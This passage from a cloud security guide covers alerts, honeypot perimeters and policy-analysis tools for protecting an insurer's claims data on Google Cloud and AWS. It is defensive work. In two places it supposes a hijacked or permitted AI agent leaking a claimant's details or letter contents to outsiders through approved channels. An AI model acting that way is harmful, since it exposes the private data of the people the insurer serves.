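  'log_id("cloudaudit.googleapis.com/activity") AND
   protoPayload.methodName=~"(ServicePerimeter|AccessLevel)" AND
   protoPayload.serviceName="accesscontextmanager.googleapis.com"' \
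  --organization=ORGANIZATION_ID
```

An alert that covers only perimeters would miss a change to `head_office`, even one that admits a new network. Group membership needs separate monitoring, because adding someone to `claims-analysts` changes neither the perimeter nor the access level.

Security Command Center can flag some dangerous changes automatically. Google Cloud's examples are removing a project from a perimeter, adding an access level to a perimeter, and adding accessible services. They don't include loose new egress rules, so the insurer should keep its own alert for those rules. Someone should also repeat the full set of tests every few months to catch changes that no alert covers.

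### Watching for denials and using decoys

After enforcement, a sudden rise in violations may mean that someone has broken a program or that an attacker is looking for a way to get data out. Google's violation dashboard shows denials across the whole organisation. Google Cloud's *Set up and view the violation dashboard* notes that the dashboard copies all the organisation's audit logs to another log store, which the customer pays for. The insurer has only two projects to watch, so it can use its existing BigQuery table instead and change the query to look for enforced denials.

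A decoy makes suspicious calls easier to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Google Cloud suggests creating "honeypot perimeters" to detect unexpected or malicious probing. The insurer could create a project called `claims-archive`, fill a bucket with invented reports and put the project in its own enforced perimeter. No program or employee has a reason to use the bucket, so even one denied request is worth investigating. The insurer should first exclude its own security scanners from the alert.

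A lack of alerts from the decoy isn't evidence of safety, because a thief who already knows where the real reports are won't open it, and neither will a hijacked agent that sends a claimant's details through an approved tool.

### Testing a data perimeter on AWS

An insurer on AWS can run the same kinds of probe, but the results are in different places. According to AWS, an "access denied" error caused by a service control policy (SCP) shows that there was an explicit deny, but not which policy it came from. An administrator has to decode the message to find the policy statement's ID, and then search the organisation's SCPs for it. Giving each statement a distinctive ID, such as `OnlyFromOurNetworks`, makes the search much quicker.

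CloudTrail can record both successful and denied calls, but it leaves out reads and writes of individual files in S3 unless the insurer turns on S3 data events. Network activity events for the insurer's VPC endpoints can record calls that an endpoint policy denies, so the insurer should turn those on too. They matter most when a probe uses credentials from a second, outside test account, because only the endpoint policy can stop such a call.

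AWS also offers IAM Access Analyzer, which checks policies without sending any requests. It examines the policies on resources such as S3 buckets and reports those that grant access to outsiders. It can also check whether a proposed policy would allow anything that an existing one doesn't, so the insurer can catch an overly permissive edit before deploying it.

The analyser uses Zelkova, a tool that Backes, Bolignano, Cook and colleagues (2018) describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula true. To check that no outsider can read the claims bucket, Zelkova builds a formula describing a read request that comes from outside the organisation and that the policy allows. If the solver proves that no such request can exist,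 the result covers every request the policy could receive, whereas fifteen probes would test only fifteen requests.

The proof covers only the policies included in the analysis, and it holds only if the formulas match how AWS enforces them. It doesn't cover traffic that those policies don't govern. For example, a program might reach the internet by a route that avoids the VPC endpoint, or an agent with permission to read a letter might repeat its contents to an outside caller. The insurer needs to run probes from the running system to find either path.
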